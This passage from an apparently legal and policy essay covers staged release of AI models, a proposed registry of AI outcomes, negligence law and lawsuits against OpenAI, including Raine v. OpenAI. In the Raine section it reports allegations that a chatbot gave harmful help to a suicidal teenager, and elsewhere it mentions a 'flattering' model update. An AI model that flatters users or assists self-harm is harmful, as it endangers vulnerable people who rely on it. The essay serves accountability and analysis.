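That is a much greater intrusion than recording a hip replacement. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal affairs, crimes, and opinions that are dangerous in some countries, and a database that joined them to medical records would be a tempting target for thieves and governments. Surgical registries have had privacy problems with far less sensitive data. The three Norwegian hospitals that sent data to the international taTME registry did not tell patients or ask for their consent. Britain's joint replacement registry obtains consent less often after accidents than for planned operations,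 because emergency patients usually cannot give it.

### The smallest registry that would work

An AI registry could avoid much of this by starting where an organisation already knows the outcomes. A telephone advice line that uses an AI system to assess chest pain can check hospital records afterwards, as it may already do for its nurses. It would need to record only a few things:

- the snapshot, together with its instructions, tools and settings;
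- the setting, such as an advice line, a hospital ward or a benefits office;
- the number of times people used the system for that task;
- one or two outcomes chosen beforehand, such as a heart attack within a week in someone whom the system had told to stay at home.

The software should fill in the snapshot automatically. Norway's registry failed because someone had to add a box for each new operation, and an AI registry that relied on a fixed list of models would be out of date within weeks.

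Suppose 100,000 people ask the advice line about chest pain and 2,000 of them are having heart attacks. With one snapshot of the model, 40 of the 2,000 are told to stay at home, and with the next, for the same number of callers, 80 are. Chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. With only 10,000 callers for each snapshot, the numbers would be four and eight, and chance could easily explain the difference. If the developer changed the model every 27 days, the median gap for ChatGPT's default model in 2026, the line would need about 3,700 chest-pain calls a day to judge each version before the next arrived. A single hospital could not get that many calls, but several national advice lines could pool their figures. A smaller service could keep each snapshot for longer.

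The advice lines would themselves match calls to medical records and send the registry only totals, so no conversation would leave the organisation that held it. They could also report on open-weight models, whose developers have no logs to share. Health services could make reporting a condition of buying the system, without waiting for a new law.

An independent body would have to hold the totals, publish them for every supplier on the same terms, and be able to check a sample against the original records. Developers could help pay for it through a fixed fee, but none should be able to withhold a bad result. The body would also need a rule for acting on what it found, such as starting an immediate review if a new snapshot missed 50% more heart attacks than the old one.

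Such a registry would leave out people who ask a chatbot about chest pain at home. Developers could invite a random sample of them to answer a few questions a month later. Many would not reply, and anyone who had died could not, so the survey would understate the worst harms unless participants also agreed to let researchers check their medical records.

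## What the comparison can show in a negligence claim

If a registry showed that a model had told too many people with heart attacks to stay at home, their families might sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed their relative a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than the law requires, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates, usually physical injury or damage to property.

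According to Choi (2024) in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, duty is rarely in dispute because American courts now recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. But careless conduct supports a negligence claim only if it injures someone. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has not been legally negligent. A developer could likewise skip every stage of testing and owe nothing if nobody came to harm.

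The comparison with surgery is mainly relevant to breach. It can help a court decide whether a developer acted unreasonably by releasing a model to everyone when it could have started with a few users.

### The argument for a claimant

Claimants could first show that the precaution was available. Surgeons and drug companies limit early exposure, and AI companies have done so too, with GPT-2 in 2019, the previews of 2026 and their programmes for vetted users. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it would offer the model's new audio and video abilities to a small group of trusted partners first. A company that could stage one part of a model would find it hard to argue that it could not stage the rest.

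A court judges a release by what was reasonable at the time, so the dates of these examples matter. California law also generally stops claimants from using precautions a defendant took after an accident to prove negligence. The 2026 previews would therefore be weak evidence in a case about GPT-4o, but could be good evidence against a company that released a dangerous model in 2027 without a preview.

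A developer might reply that its competitors also release their models to everyone at once, which would help its case but not settle it. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners then supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Choi applies the same rule to AI, writing that following industry standards is no defence if the entire industry takes too little care.

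### The argument for a developer

The developer can point out that IDEAL is voluntary and that surgeons often skip its stages. Surgery therefore shows that staging is possible, but is weak evidence that omitting it is negligent. Surgeons also start small partly because they are still learning the operation, a reason that does not apply to a finished model.

Causation is a stronger defence, because the claimant has to show that a staged release would probably have revealed the fault in time for the developer to fix it. OpenAI's small test of its flattering update in April 2025 did not reveal the fault in time. Delay can also harm users if the new model is better than the old one.

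The developer can argue that no profession has set a standard for releasing AI models, so surgeons' customs don't bind it. This argument can backfire, because without a profession's customs to rely on, a jury may decide what was reasonable.

### Should AI developers be judged as professionals?

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides how a reasonable person would have acted. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally told juries to ask only whether the doctor departed from the customs of the profession.

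| Issue | Ordinary reasonable care | Professional custom |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The jury | Practitioners, usually through expert witnesses |
| Most developers skip the staged step | Evidence for the developer, which the jury may reject | Normally a complete defence |
| Developers disagree about staging | The jury decides what was reasonable | Following an accepted minority practice is enough |
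| The user's contract excludes liability | Sometimes valid | Not valid |

Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that courts should defer to custom when work depends more on judgement than on exact science, sometimes causes serious harm even when done well, and is essential to society. Courts first deferred to doctors' customs when medical education was still unsettled and the profession had little prestige, so degrees and licences do not explain the deference.

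AI development partly meets the first condition, because engineers choose many training settings by trial and error. It meets the second, but in 2024 Choi thought it did not yet meet the third. Choi therefore preferred strict liability for the time being. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence courts, favored strict liability for aviation in 1938, partly because flying was not yet "common" or "essential". AI is now common, with more than a billion people using chatbots, so this argument for strict liability has weakened. It is less clear that AI is essential in the way medicine is.

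Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell, agrees about strict liability in the near term but finds the three conditions vague. Judges would have to decide when a service becomes "essential", and later courts might find their decision hard to undo. Crootof also suggests that courts could apply the professional standard to some decisions and ordinary care to others. That division would suit staged release, because a jury may struggle to judge how an engineer set up a neural network but can understand a decision to release a model to 100 million people instead of one million.

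The choice of standard could decide a case. Crootof wrote in 2024 that a jury applying ordinary care could find that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT so widely. OpenAI could reply under the professional standard that it did more than custom required, because there were no norms for responsible release. Two leading companies have since held previews of models with strong hacking abilities, so a custom may be forming for such models, though not for everyday chatbots.

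Sharma (2025), who wants AI engineering to be a licensed profession, doubts that a new standard of care would change much without professional institutions to support it. But courts may be growing less willing to defer to custom, even in medicine. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that lets juries find a customary practice inadequate in some circumstances. The institute also began a project on civil liability for AI that year.

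### A worked example

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, the figure to multiply by the loss is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose a company with 100 million weekly users could release a new chatbot to 1 per cent of them four weeks before releasing it to everyone else. The figures below are invented, except for the value of a life, which is close to the US Department of Transportation's. The last column shows how far each figure would have to change, with the others fixed, before the precaution stopped being worthwhile.

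| Assumption | Value | Not worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model handles suicidal users dangerously | 10% | Below about 3% |
| Extra deaths from such a fault at full release | 5 a week | Below about 1.5 a week |
| Time until the company finds and repairs the fault after a full release | 52 weeks | Below about 15 weeks |
| Chance that the staged step reveals the fault and leads to a repair | 50% | Below about 15% |
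| Value of preventing one death | $13 million | Below about $3.8 million |
| Cost of waiting to each of the other 99 million users | 10 cents a week | Above about 40 cents a week |
| Cost of reviewing the early conversations | $10 million | Above about $129 million |

A faulty model would cause 260 deaths in a year. The staged step would prevent 13 deaths on average (10 per cent × 50 per cent × 260), a benefit valued at $169 million. Waiting would cost users about $40 million and the review would cost about $10 million, for a total burden of about $50 million. On these figures, the company should take the precaution.

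The result depends on the chance of finding the fault, which a badly designed step can reduce to almost zero. Even if the model were faulty, the company could expect only 0.2 extra deaths among its one million early users in four weeks, so it could not find the fault by counting deaths. If it looked only at users' ratings, it would probably find nothing and the delay would be wasted. But if 0.15 per cent of the early users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in 2025, reviewers could examine conversations from about 1,500 people a week.

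The cost of waiting is also uncertain. Some people might value a better model at more than 40 cents a week. If the new model's better medical advice also prevented one death a week, a four-week delay would lead to about four more deaths, valued at $52 million. That would double the burden, and the staged step would need about a 30 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. Courts seldom ask juries to do such calculations, but each side's experts could argue over the same quantities.

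### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The claims that follow are allegations.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written for the family, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present a new model. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for faults. The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports" and quotes an unnamed employee who said the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model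 was safe. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation in similar words, but the repetition does not strengthen it. Internal records and testimony could provide stronger support.

In their negligent design claim, the family allege that a reasonable company would have tested the model thoroughly, stopped conversations about suicide, and provided age checks and parental controls. They do not allege that OpenAI should have started with fewer users. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o's launch, so a staged release lasting a few weeks would have ended before then. It could have protected him only if it had revealed the fault and OpenAI had fixed it.

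A better test might have revealed the fault without exposing any users. The complaint cites OpenAI's later figures, which show that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time in single-question tests but only 73.5 per cent of the time in longer conversations. OpenAI published the second figure in August 2025, and it may not describe the version released in May 2024. Still, it supports the claim of inadequate testing more than a claim about the number of early users.

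A check in February 2025 might have mattered more than one at launch. The complaint alleges that OpenAI changed its rules for the model that month, moving suicide and self-harm from the list of forbidden content to a section that called for extra care. The new rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, but the family argues that this was ineffective because they also prohibited it from ending the conversation. Testing that change in long conversations would have addressed the alleged danger two months before Adam's death.

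OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its answer of November 2025, it blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product and said he had broken its terms of service, TechSpot reported. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

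The referrals are relevant to both breach and causation, though the complaint alleges the model also gave harmful help alongside them. The misuse argument looks weaker, because a company with millions of teenage users could foresee that some would confide in its chatbot.

Altman has also defended releasing models early. On the day Adam died, he told an audience that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". This resembles the reasoning behind stage-gating, but releasing a model to everyone skips the stages. An individual user may also face high stakes even when those for society are low.

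### The other lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made false claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents. In June, the Florida Attorney General brought a similar case under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and under common law.

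State lawsuits that accuse a company of deception depend less on the comparison with surgery, because the state has to show that the company's statements were misleading, not that a staged release would have prevented a particular injury. A company that released a model to everyone and described its testing honestly might defeat a deception claim but still lose a negligence case.

In October 2026, the claims by the eight states and Florida were pending in nine state courts. California had grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, and four more plaintiffs sued that month. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the industry. In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected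 its chatbot's output. The judge did not decide whether the company had been careless.

### Safety frameworks and reporting laws as evidence

A developer's published safety framework can show which precautions the developer considered necessary and feasible. The Raine complaint uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this way, alleging that staff were dismayed that the company treated it as an afterthought. But that framework deals with catastrophic dangers. Breaking it may suggest that OpenAI was in a hurry, but it shows little about how carefully the company tested conversations about suicide.

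Official standards can carry more weight. Choi notes that breaching one could help to prove negligence, while compliance would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. Courts can also treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, though usually only if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's frontier AI law is mainly about catastrophes, so a violation would support a claim by victims of a huge cyberattack more than one by the family of a single chatbot user.

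Incident reports could help prove that a danger was foreseeable. If a developer had reported that a model attacked real computer systems, it would struggle to argue that a second attack was unforeseeable. Claimants would probably need a court order to see the full report, because California publishes only anonymised summaries.

Developers may respond to this risk by making their frameworks vague. A company that promised to withdraw a model after 250 harmful answers would struggle to defend keeping it on sale after 300. But if the company had withdrawn the model at 250, the promise would be good evidence that it had taken care.
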